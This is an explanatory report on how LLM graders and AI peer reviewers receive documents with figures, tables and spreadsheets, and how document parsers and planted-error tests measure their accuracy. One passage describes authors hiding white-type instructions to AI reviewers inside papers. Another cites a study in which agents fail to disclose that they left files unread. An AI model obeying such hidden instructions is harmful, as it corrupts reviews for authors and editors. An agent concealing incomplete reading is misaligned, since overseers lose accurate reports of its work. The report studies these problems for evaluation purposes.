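# Limits of text-only LLM assessment: evaluating documents with code, datasets and figures

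## What does a language-model grader receive when it is given a document?

A language-model grader, or LLM grader, is a large language model that scores, ranks or reviews a submission. An operator sends it the submission, instructions and often a rubric (a fixed list of criteria), and it returns a score, a preference or a written critique. Researchers also call it a judge or, when the submission is a scientific paper, an AI reviewer.

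These graders are now used in peer review, coursework and AI development. AI review of papers reached production scale in 2026, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). *FMMD* (Zhuang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 33% of researchers had used AI to help with peer review. It also describes trials at two AI conferences. At ICLR 2025, language models gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews, and at AAAI-26 they drafted comments for reviewers to draw on. Emirtekin (2025) reviewed 49 studies of automated assessment, which includes coursework. According to *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), that review found that models such as GPT-4 often agreed closely with human evaluators, though problems of bias and hallucination remained. AI developers also grade the output of other AI systems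 to compare models, supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning and filter synthetic training data (You, Cai and colleagues, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

Many submissions include artifacts, which in this report means any parts that are not running text, such as figures, tables, scripts, datasets, spreadsheets or slide decks. Supplementary files are artifacts that accompany the main document, such as the code and data behind a paper. Office work relies on artifacts even more heavily. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, requires a standalone file in 176 of them, including 45 PDF reports, 42 Word documents, 34 presentations and 32 spreadsheets. A human marker opens these files, but a model receives whatever the surrounding software puts into its input, which varies a good deal.

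### Three routes into the model

A model can receive a file as extracted text, as page images, or through tools. Text extraction takes the characters from the file's text layer or reads them by optical character recognition. Page rendering turns each page or sheet into an image. With tools, the model starts with little more than a list of file names and opens files itself. A grader that works this way, in several steps, is called an agentic grader.

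Suppose a sales report contains a bar chart of quarterly revenue and a table of revenue by region, and comes with a workbook. Cell B14 of the workbook shows a total of 4,210, and its formula is =SUM(B2:B12). The range should run to B13, so the total leaves out one region.

| | Text extraction | Page rendering | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | The caption, perhaps some labels, no bars | The picture, at limited resolution | The picture, or the data behind it, on request |
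| Table | The numbers, with rows and columns more or less intact | Numbers and grid, as pixels | Cells as data, on request |
| Cell B14 | Usually just 4,210 | A picture of 4,210 | Formula and value, on request |

The bottom row needs a qualification, because an Excel file stores both a formula and its last calculated value, and whoever writes the converter decides which to export. Text can therefore include formulas, but only if the converter exports them. Page images cannot include them, and Singh and colleagues add that these images can cut off wide sheets.

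Extraction sometimes gives the grader text that a human reader doesn't see. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers in white type. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI peer review, tests this trick on models that receive text but not on models that receive page images, because the white type is invisible in the images.

### The file type often decides

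What a grader receives depends on the file type, the upload path and the model. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the OpenAI API sends a vision-capable model both the text and the page images of a PDF. For Word files, slide decks and code, it sends only the text and drops embedded images and charts. For a spreadsheet, it sends up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, plus a model-written summary. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models see PDFs as pages but receive other document types as plain text without their charts. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes sending the model page images together with the extracted text.

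The charts in a slide deck reach the model if the deck is sent as a PDF, but not if it is sent as a .pptx file. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to convert to PDF first.

Consumer products add their own rules for handling files. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise uses both text and images from a PDF attached to a prompt, but only text from a PDF stored in a project's files. It usually sends spreadsheets to Python. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, ChatGPT on other plans extracts a document's text and discards its images. Claude also uses only text from project files, except for multimodal PDFs, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?* These help pages are undated, and the defaults may change. The defaults they describe make it easy to do text-only grading, in which the model receives only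 text, even with a multimodal model that can process figures.

Research systems have the same bias, but theirs comes from the available data. Zhuang and colleagues found that most public datasets for automated paper review pair plain text with review comments. They identified only one earlier dataset that paired figures, tables and equations with material from reviews.

### Image tokens and the context window

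A language model processes text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each. To feed it an image, software lays a grid over the picture and the model converts each square into a list of numbers, which takes up a place in the input much as a text token does. In Claude models the squares measure 28 by 28 pixels, so Anthropic's *Vision* gives the cost of an image as

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

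where the brackets mean rounding up. Each model also has a ceiling, and the software shrinks any image that exceeds it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* works through an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1075 × 1520 pixels and would cost 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Older Claude models allow 1,568, so the page shrinks to 924 × 1307. Axis labels in 6-point type go from roughly 11 pixels to 9. Claude 4.7 and later models allow 4,784 tokens and take the page at full size.

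OpenAI divides images into squares of 32 × 32 pixels. At the "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts 2,500 squares, so a 2048 × 2048 image shrinks to 1600 × 1600; the "original" setting keeps such an image at full size. Google counts a PDF page as 258 tokens and, from Gemini 3 on, lets the caller choose the resolution. Two graders can therefore receive quite different amounts of detail from the same figures. OpenAI also warns that its models may struggle with graphs in which colors or line styles (solid, dashed, dotted) vary, as they often do in scientific plots.

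All these tokens have to fit in the context window, which is everything the model can refer to while it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Instructions, documents, images, tool results and the model's own output all count toward its limit. The limit is a million tokens for current Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* estimates that a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

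The context window has ample room for a paper, but may not have room for its supplementary files as well. One request to Claude can include 600 PDF pages, but at Anthropic's estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens a page, that many pages would take 0.9 to 1.8 million tokens before any images. A data file of 100,000 rows, at 20 tokens a row, takes two million. The interface rejects input that is too long, and Anthropic warns that even below the limit, accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

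Operators therefore choose which text to give the grader. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents from their code and documentation, gives its LLM graders at most 90,000 characters per agent and at most 14,000 from any one file, in a fixed order of priority. If a safeguard is in the part of a long file that gets cut, the grader rates the agent as if the safeguard did not exist.

### Three ways to miss the same error

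Suppose a grader approves the workbook and misses the fault in B14. There are three possible causes, and they call for different repairs.

The model may never have received the formula. You et al. write an ordinary, non-agentic grader as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verdict ŷ depends only on the model J, the submission x and the supplied context C. If the formula is in neither x nor C, even a better model cannot read it. At best, the model can add up the rows and notice that the total is wrong.

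*OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. An LLM working from an action log and screenshots matched the human verdict on 95 tasks, while a program that inspected the application's actual state matched it on 113. The paper attributes the gap to the LLM's narrow view of the screen, which meant it had to infer what it couldn't see. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the LLM could request more screenshots and could misread the ones it had.

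A grader can also misread material that it has received. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agentic graders, includes a coding task in which the correct repair changed the input size of one neural-network layer from 256 to 512. The agent under assessment added an unrelated line instead. The paper classes the grader's failure as misinterpreted tool output and explains that the grader lacked the knowledge to identify the real bug, so more files would not have helped.

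The remaining possibility is that the grader had the workbook in its folder but never opened it, or opened it and looked only at the values. Singh and colleagues observe that current agents tend to convert a folder of files to plain text, Markdown or CSV, even though they could view the pages as images. An agent that exports the workbook to CSV usually loses the formulas, so it grades only text despite having had access to the full file.

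The log of tool calls can show this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measures which lines of the supplied files appeared in an agent's tool results, then checks what the agent disclosed about its coverage. It labels an agent that discloses incomplete reading "admission" and one that doesn't mention the gap "omission". Some runs accessed every file but still left lines unread. Selective reading is often sensible, so an unread line is a problem only when a verdict depends on it.

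Labels in failure reports can be inaccurate, though. *AJ-Bench* files one case under "failed to call tools" even though the grader searched for the required file, found that it did not exist and said so. The recorded verdict was still a pass. The paper suggests that the grader may have exhausted its token budget or that the software that extracts verdicts may have had a bug, neither of which relates to evidence.

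To separate missing evidence from misreading in graders without tools, evaluators can hold the model fixed and change the input. Gao and colleagues prepared 240 papers in three forms for this kind of comparison: text only, text plus the extracted figures and tables, and pages as images. If a grader does better once it has the figures, the text-only version lacked something the grader could use. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have misread the figures, or the task may not have needed them.

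### How studies score a grader

Many experiments use planted errors, which researchers put into a document on purpose so that they know what there is to find. Say a paper contains 10 planted errors and a grader reports 8 problems, 6 of which are planted errors. Then

detection rate (recall) = known errors reported / all known errors = 6/10 = 60%

precision = real errors reported / all problems reported = 6/8 = 75%

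The precision figure is calculated as if the other two reports were wrong, but they may describe real mistakes that were already in the original paper. To account for this, Zubeldia and colleagues also run each reviewer on a clean copy of the paper and check the problems it raises there, partly with a panel of models and partly with executed code and computer algebra.

The textbook false-positive rate is

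false-positive rate = sound items flagged as wrong / all sound items

This works for a checklist but not for a free-form review, because nobody can count the correct statements in a paper. Some studies may instead divide by the number of problems raised, which gives 1 − precision, so two "false-positive rates" of 10% can measure different things.

When a grader marks pass or fail against human markers, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which both give the same verdict. The program in *OpenComputer* scored 113/120, or 94%. The weakness of the measure is that two markers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

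κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each marker gives a pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human passes 80 of 100 criteria. Grader A also passes 80, and the two agree on 70 passes and 10 fails, so observed agreement is pₒ = 0.80. Chance agreement is pₑ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives κ = 0.12/0.32 ≈ 0.38. Grader B passes all 100 criteria without opening anything. It also agrees with the human on 80, but its chance agreement is pₑ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so κ = 0.

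The same arithmetic reproduces a published figure. In a 50-task study, the agentic grader of Singh and colleagues agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criterion judgments. The two pass rates were 69.1% and 69.9%, which gives a chance agreement of 57.6% and κ = (0.962 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.91. This is high, but the grader had an easier task than a peer reviewer does. Each rubric criterion states the expected value, so the grader compares a file with an answer key, without access to the task's input files. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, but failed only 2.1% of those they had passed. If a failed criterion counts as the error to detect, the grader's detection rate was about 93% and its false-positive rate about 2%.

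## What is lost when a document is turned into text or page images?

A grader can read a PDF or a scan as text only after a program called a document parser converts it. Current parsers are very good at words, fairly good at tables and formulas, and uneven on charts. Page images keep the layout and the charts but lose fine detail and anything the page doesn't show. Length limits can also remove whole sections from either form.

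### From page to text

A PDF's text layer stores characters with their positions on the page, but not always in reading order. A scan may have no text layer, in which case the parser must work from the page image. Many recent parsers give the page image to a vision-language model, which transcribes it into Markdown, HTML or LaTeX.

The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a page image is unclear, an OCR model may fall back on what documents usually contain, and so skip a difficult passage or invent one. Evaluations have found made-up text, extra table rows and merged columns. The parser olmOCR 2 invented text when given blank pages because a bug had kept such pages out of its training data. Fixing the bug did not change the parser's benchmark scores, so the benchmark had not detected the fault.

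The parser must also put the text in order. If it reads straight across a two-column page, it joins half a sentence on the left to half a sentence on the right. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang et al., 2026) lists 240 types of parsing error and rates this one critical, meaning that it can mislead a reader. It rates a footnote in the middle of a sentence as major, one level lower. A grader that receives such text may blame the author for incoherent writing. Other critical errors, such as a dropped "not" or two percentages swapped within a paragraph, leave no visible trace.

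Tables are harder because their meaning depends on position. Suppose the heading "2025" spans two columns, "Plan" and "Actual", and "2026" spans two more. Plain text has no merged cells, so the parser has to repeat each heading or leave blanks in the right places. Otherwise, the grader can't tell which year an "Actual" figure belongs to. A table that runs onto a second page adds another problem if its headings appear only on the first. Li and colleagues report that MPDocBench-Parse, a recent test of multipage parsing, found weaknesses in joining content across pages.

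Equations depend on the position of their symbols too. If a parser loses a superscript, 10⁵ becomes 105. Losing strikethrough in an edited contract makes a deleted clause read as if it were still in force.

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) asked language models to compare papers with their code and report mismatches. Character recognition had dropped a term from a formula in one paper, so Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a mismatch that did not exist. The extracted text gave no sign that a term was missing. A manual check of the model's extra reports on 20 papers found only three false alarms, including this one.

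Figures often disappear altogether. Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed them on purpose and kept the captions, which is reasonable for a study of methods and code. But a grader who reads "Figure 3 shows that accuracy levels off after 50 rounds" then has no evidence for the claim except a caption that may only repeat it. If the parser also moves the caption, the grader may not know which result it describes. Some parsers replace a chart with a written description, but a description such as "a rising line" doesn't give the values needed to check the claim.

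### What page images leave out

Rendering the page as an image preserves column layout, superscripts and charts, which avoids most of these problems. The main drawback is lost resolution, because software shrinks pages that exceed a model's limit. Li and colleagues note that early image encoders worked at 224 to 384 pixels and could miss small characters or fine table lines. Current models accept much larger images.

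Blurred numbers are probably riskier than blurred words, because a model can guess a word from the rest of the sentence. A column of measurements is in some ways closer to scrambled text, which offers few such clues. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which the parser MonkeyOCRv2 read scrambled text in images only 448 pixels on the long side. It read 55.4% correctly, or 72.1% after its developers also trained its image encoder to reconstruct the pixels of document pages.

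An image also shows only what the renderer draws, so it leaves out a spreadsheet's formulas and hidden rows. A wide sheet may be cut off, or it may continue onto further pages without its row labels. A sheet that has been cut off can look complete, so a grader may conclude that the author left out a column that is in the file.

### Where the input stops

Length limits apply to both text and page images. According to Zubeldia and colleagues, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service that reviews uploaded papers, reads only the first 15 pages of a PDF. They also cut the input to OpenReviewer-8B, another system in their test, at 15 pages.

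The 15-page limit probably had little effect on the Stanford system's results in that test. Four of the 15 astrophysics papers ran past page 15, but by only 11 pages in total out of 197. The system missed 59% of the planted errors, and the unread pages can explain only a small part of that unless the errors were concentrated at the end. However, the test excluded papers longer than 20 pages, and the same limit would remove three quarters of a 60-page submission.

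A page limit removes appendices first because they come at the end of a paper. Authors tend to put proofs, extra experiments and details of the data there. A grader may therefore complain that a paper lacks a check that is reported in full in an appendix the grader never received.

Truncation can also happen during parsing. A vision-language model has a limit on how much it can write, and Doulcet and colleagues count output that stops early as a critical error. Operators can catch this by comparing the page counts of the file and the extracted text. They can also tell the grader which pages are missing, so it doesn't treat them as absent from the submission.

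### How accurate are current parsers?

Three benchmarks give a fairly recent picture, and each measures something different.

OmniDocBench v1.6 contains 1,651 PDF pages in 10 document categories, according to *TeleOCR* (2026). *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) sets out its measures:

- For text, the scorer counts the character changes needed to turn the parser's output into the correct text, relative to length.
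- For formulas, it renders the output and the correct version as images and compares the characters. This measure is called CDM.
- For tables, it counts the changes needed to turn one table's HTML into the other's, relative to the size of the table. This measure is called TEDS.

The benchmark's overall score is the average of these three. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that reading order is scored separately and doesn't count toward the average. A parser can therefore put intact paragraphs in the wrong order and still get a high overall score. The overall score doesn't cover charts either.

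As of October 2026, the eight specialized systems that Li and colleagues selected scored between 93.3 and 96.9 overall. Their text scores differed by at most 1.75 points, but their table scores differed by up to 8.78. General-purpose models on the official leaderboard scored between 83.8 and 93.7.

ParseBench-2 (November 2026) covers 4,317 pages and includes a full data table for each chart. It allows small differences where a value has to be estimated from an axis. Across 44 configurations, chart scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several parsers describe charts by default instead of extracting the data.

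| System | Benchmark | Text | Tables | Formulas | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | OmniDocBench v1.6 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 | – |
| FireRed-OCR | OmniDocBench v1.6 | 96.3 | 88.0 | 95.4 | – |
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | ParseBench-2 | 90.3 | 94.6 | – | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ParseBench-2 | 92.7 | 94.1 | – | 74.1 |
| Gemini 4 argon (low) | ParseBench-2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | – | 68.2 |

A dash means the benchmark has no separate score for that element. Scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because ParseBench-2 deducts more for serious errors. LlamaIndex created ParseBench-2 and sells LlamaParse, which ranks first, so the ranking calls for some caution. The drop in scores from tables to charts is more convincing, since it also appears in the Claude and Gemini results.

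The third benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, uses pass/fail checks that work like software tests, as *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. It has eight categories, including tables, mathematics from research papers, old scans and long passages of tiny text, but none for charts. Its overall score is the average of the eight, but published scores don't always include them all. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) points out that the developers of LightOnOCR-2-1B, a small parser, published a score of 83.2 that left out the category for page headers and footers. Including the parser's 19.7 in that category would lower its average to about 75.3.

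That gap may have little to do with how well the parser reads. According to Doulcet and colleagues, olmOCR-Bench requires a parser to omit running headers and footers, OmniDocBench ignores them, and their own benchmark counts them as content. A parser that copies every header faithfully would fail olmOCR-Bench's test but do well on theirs.

High scores on one benchmark also carry over poorly to other benchmarks. TeleOCR leads Li and colleagues' OmniDocBench table with 96.9 but scores 86.9 on the clean pages of PureDocBench. The parser GLM-OCR scores 95.2 on OmniDocBench, but *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives its score on Wild-OmniDocBench as 85.1. *P2TPO* (2026) notes that Wild-OmniDocBench, a robustness test, reuses OmniDocBench's source pages. Older designs can score much lower on poor images. In a test that Li and colleagues cite, PP-StructureV3 fell from 84.7 on scanned pages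 to 38.0 on skewed ones, while every system in the comparison that used a generative model stayed above 85. This matters for coursework, which students may photograph at an angle.

### Why a high average can hide a reversed result

Suppose a page has 3,000 characters and reports an effect of −0.42. If the parser drops the minus sign, a harmful treatment looks helpful, but the text score is still 99.97 because only one character is wrong. If the sign disappears from a 40-character formula, the formula still scores about 98.7. A pass/fail test would catch the error only if someone had written a check for that number.

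A shifted column can do as much damage without changing any digits. In the table below, the first cell is blank because the trial did not record serious side effects for Drug A. The parser skips the blank and moves the other values one place to the left.

| Serious side effects | Drug A | Drug B | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed page | | 12% | 3% |
| Extracted text | 12% | 3% | |

The printed table shows that 12% of patients on Drug B had serious side effects, four times the placebo rate. In the extracted text, Drug B's rate appears to be 3%, and the high rate appears to belong to Drug A. A grader that reads only the extracted text will therefore mark the correct figure of 12% as an error and accept an incorrect figure of 3%.

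A misplaced blank cell in one row barely lowers the TEDS score. The HTML for a table with 30 rows and 8 columns has about 270 elements. Deleting the blank and inserting it in the right place takes two changes, so TEDS is about 1 − 2/270, or 99.3%.

Doulcet and colleagues designed their benchmark to deal with this. They rated each type of error by how badly it could mislead a reader, then adjusted the scoring rules so that one critical error should cost an otherwise perfect page at least 10 points out of 100. The final score is

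S = min(m, c)

where m measures how much of the page the parser recovered and c is a cap that falls with each serious error. Recovering the rest of the page can't make up for a low cap.

In one example, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that was not on the page. *ParseBench* (2026) describes the text measure in the first version of its benchmark as checking that the output keeps "all and only" the source's content. Under that measure, this output and one without the invented table both scored 98.6. Under the new measure, the output with the invented table scored 58.7 and the other scored 100.

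Even with this aim, the rules were hard to get right. An early version of the table measure treated a change from 35 to 3.5 as rewording, and it deducted the required 10 points in only 56% of the 45 tables tested. A revision raised this to 98%. Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. When Claude Haiku 5.5 compared two outputs that both contained errors, it chose the one with the more severe error 29% of the time. The severity ratings are the benchmark developers' judgment, and another user might rank the errors differently.

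For a grader, the more basic limitation is that all these scores are averages over many pages. A parser score of 97 doesn't mean that 97% of pages are free of errors, and it doesn't give the probability that the parser correctly read the one number a verdict depends on.

### Sending text and images together

The usual remedy is to give the grader both the text and the page images, because the images show charts and layout but may render some characters too small to read. A grader that finds a surprising number in the text can then check it against the image. The AI review system at the AAAI-26 conference used both forms, but survey respondents still complained of misread equations and tables (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

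The cost depends on the model. The median paper in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's dataset has 14,200 tokens of text, without figures or references. Suppose such a paper has 13 pages:

| Input | Tokens for images | Total with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 14,200 |
| With images at Google's 258 tokens a page | 3,354 | 17,554 |
| With images at 130 dots per inch, current Claude models | 27,885 | 42,085 |
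| With images at the current Claude ceiling of 4,784 tokens a page | 62,192 | 76,392 |

Images can therefore add about a quarter to the input or make it more than five times as long. A higher scanning resolution doesn't always help. An A4 page at 250 dots per inch would need 74 × 105 = 7,770 tokens by Anthropic's formula, so the software would shrink it to just under 200 dots per inch to fit the limit. An operator who needs more detail can crop the figure and send it as a separate image.

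Parsing also costs money. In ParseBench-2, the average cost per page was $0.004 for the cheapest LlamaParse setting among the top ten systems and $0.065 for Claude Opus 5.5. At those rates, a 13-page paper is cheap to parse, at between 5 and 85 cents, but a 600-page bundle of appendices would cost up to $39.

A grader given both the text and the page images may not compare them. Li and colleagues note that plain Markdown, HTML or LaTeX output generally doesn't record where on the page each piece of text came from. The grader has to find the matching cell or equation itself, and it may trust the text without checking. Some parsers return coordinates with the text, which makes the check easier.

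Text and page images both come from the visible page, so neither contains the formula behind a spreadsheet total, the exact data points behind a chart or the script that produced a table. A grader needs the original files to check these, which is why Singh and colleagues gave their grader tools to open them.

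## Which errors can a grader find from the text alone?

A text-only grader can find an error if something else in the text conflicts with it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of an abstract that claims a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results section gives 2.25. A grader can see that conflict without opening a data file. Another of the paper's examples is a method that "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", although by the usual convention a result is significant only if p is below 0.05.

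*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes software that checks for many errors a grader can find from the text alone, such as percentages that don't add up to 100, totals that don't match their parts, and sample sizes that change between sections without explanation. The software also checks for causal claims that the study design can't support.

Other faults are omissions. If a drug trial has no control group, the paper may not contradict itself, so the grader has to know that the trial needed one and notice that it is missing. Outside knowledge also helps a grader catch some plain mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a published paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs, when the real figure was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 caught the mistake without a search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

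### Impossible means and p-values

A grader can find some conflicts only by doing a little arithmetic. Brown and Heathers's GRIM test (2017) checks whether a reported mean is possible when every answer is a whole number, since such a mean must equal a whole-number total divided by the number of respondents.

Suppose 20 people answer a survey question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers would have to add up to 20 × 3.47 = 69.4, which is impossible because whole numbers have a whole-number total. Rounding can't explain the figure either, since a total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50.

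However, the mistake may be in the sample size. If one person skipped the question, a total of 66 from 19 people gives a mean of 3.474, which rounds to 3.47. GRIM therefore shows that the mean and the sample size are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. According to *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, the cause is likely to be carelessness and is only rarely dishonesty.

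The GRIM test works best on small samples. With 20 respondents, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so a randomly mistyped mean would fail about 80% of the time. With 100 respondents, every ending is possible and the test can't detect anything. The same happens if 20 people each answer five questions and the paper averages all 100 answers. *Statistical heartburn* applied GRIM to four papers about diners at a pizza buffet. These papers suited the test because almost all their means came from groups of fewer than 100 people.

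A program called statcheck does a similar job for p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Authors usually report it with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which together determine what the p-value should be. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value from these numbers and compares it with the reported one (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*).

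Statcheck accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" because it allows for rounding. A t of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055, but the reported t may have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05. Those values give p-values from .0613 down to .0498, and the lowest is just under .05.

If the paper had reported t(28) = 1.80 with the same p < .05, the recalculated two-tailed p-value would be about .08. Statcheck would flag this as a gross inconsistency, because the recalculated p-value is not significant. But it would accept the result if the article mentioned a one-tailed test anywhere, since the one-tailed p-value is about .04.

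Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 258,105 results from 16,695 psychology articles. About half the articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Reviewers and editors had presumably read most of these articles before publication.

Statcheck is accurate on the results it can read. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which Statcheck's sensitivity was above 83% and its specificity above 96%. But when Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check of 49 articles, it read only 67.5% of the results. Most of the others were in tables or had an extra statistic between the test result and the p-value. Some PDFs also store "<" and "=" as pictures, which disappear in text extraction.

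According to *Kurate* (2026), most such tools perform only one type of check. A language model can look for many types of error and handle unusual formats, but it can make arithmetic mistakes. It is therefore sensible to have the model find the numbers and a script do the calculation.

### How researchers plant errors

Researchers test graders with planted errors because nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary paper. They alter a passage in a paper they assume is sound, and a person or another language model decides whether the grader's comments identify the change. In an early study, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one error in each. They tested GPT-4, which found seven of the errors, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

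How well a grader performs depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors ranging from "affect" in place of "effect" to methods that contradict the results, and a grader could do well on one kind and badly on the other.

Researchers now often use language models to write the errors. This makes large tests affordable, but the inserted sentences may read oddly and so be easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 50 contradictions that GPT-4.1 had written. The raters found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

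The change may also not be a real error. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning researchers checked a sample and accepted 53 of 59 errors generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 generated by GPT-5.

The automated scoring is also imperfect. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to decide whether a review had caught the planted contradiction. In 50 cases where a person had confirmed that the review caught it, o3 agreed 86.8% of the time, so the published detection rates are probably a little low.

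The biggest uncertainty is whether planted errors resemble those authors make. A grader that finds 70% of planted errors may find far fewer real ones.

### Missing information is harder to notice

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on 62 categories that included statistics, measurement and causal inference. The first version's errors were so basic that the models found them too easily for the test to be useful. To make it harder, Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required, and cut the sentence in another paper explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure.

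Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review services.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
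| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Differences of a few errors mean little in a test of this size, and newer models may do better. The systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments. The top system made about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

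Different systems missed different errors. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times didn't find any more. An operator who can afford several passes would therefore probably find more errors by using different models than by rerunning one.

All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's details of preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, experimental manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A rubric item on whether the paper includes such a statement would probably help, because the grader would no longer have to think of checking for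 it.

Litvak spot-checked the errors and the automated scoring but did not verify all 100 errors by hand. The top score has some outside support, though. Litvak cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and found 71.6% of the errors with its best setup.

### Contradictions and broken claims

A contradiction in the main claim matters more than one in a minor detail, so Teo and colleagues recorded how important each planted contradiction was. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map the claims and evidence in 257 AI conference papers as a network. GPT-4.1 then rewrote passages at different distances from a main claim in the network. In one paper, for example, it changed the description of an algorithm from as fast as the original to slower. This produced 1,164 contradictions, each in its own copy of a paper.

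Their own review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims when it wrote four reviews of each paper. That was about four times the rate of the next-best system. Every system found fewer contradictions farther from a main claim.

Much of that lead may not be due to the system's design, because the rival systems used OpenAI models. One of them, LLM-Review, also read only the first 6,500 tokens of a paper. When Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4 and removed that limit, it improved considerably, though it still trailed their own system. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of reading more of the paper.

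All the systems did worse on real errors. Teo and colleagues tested them on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn. Their own system raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases, and exactly the same problem in 16%. The other systems raised a similar problem in 5% to 18% of cases. The comparison with planted errors is a little unfair, since most of these papers were in mathematics or physics and some withdrawal notes were vague. Still, the gap between 70% and 26% is a good reason not to use a planted-error score to predict how well a system will find real errors.

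*FLAWS* was designed to be harder. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write more than 13,000 errors into machine-learning papers. Each error was meant to invalidate a main claim but be detectable from the paper's text. The researchers then removed the easy errors, including those that the model that wrote them could find in a fresh attempt, and kept 713 altered papers. Each tested model could quote up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. The table shows how often the error was in the first passage, the first three or any of the ten.

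| Model | First passage | First three | All ten | Median passages quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5 gained partly by quoting more passages. With only one passage each, the models were within four percentage points of each other.

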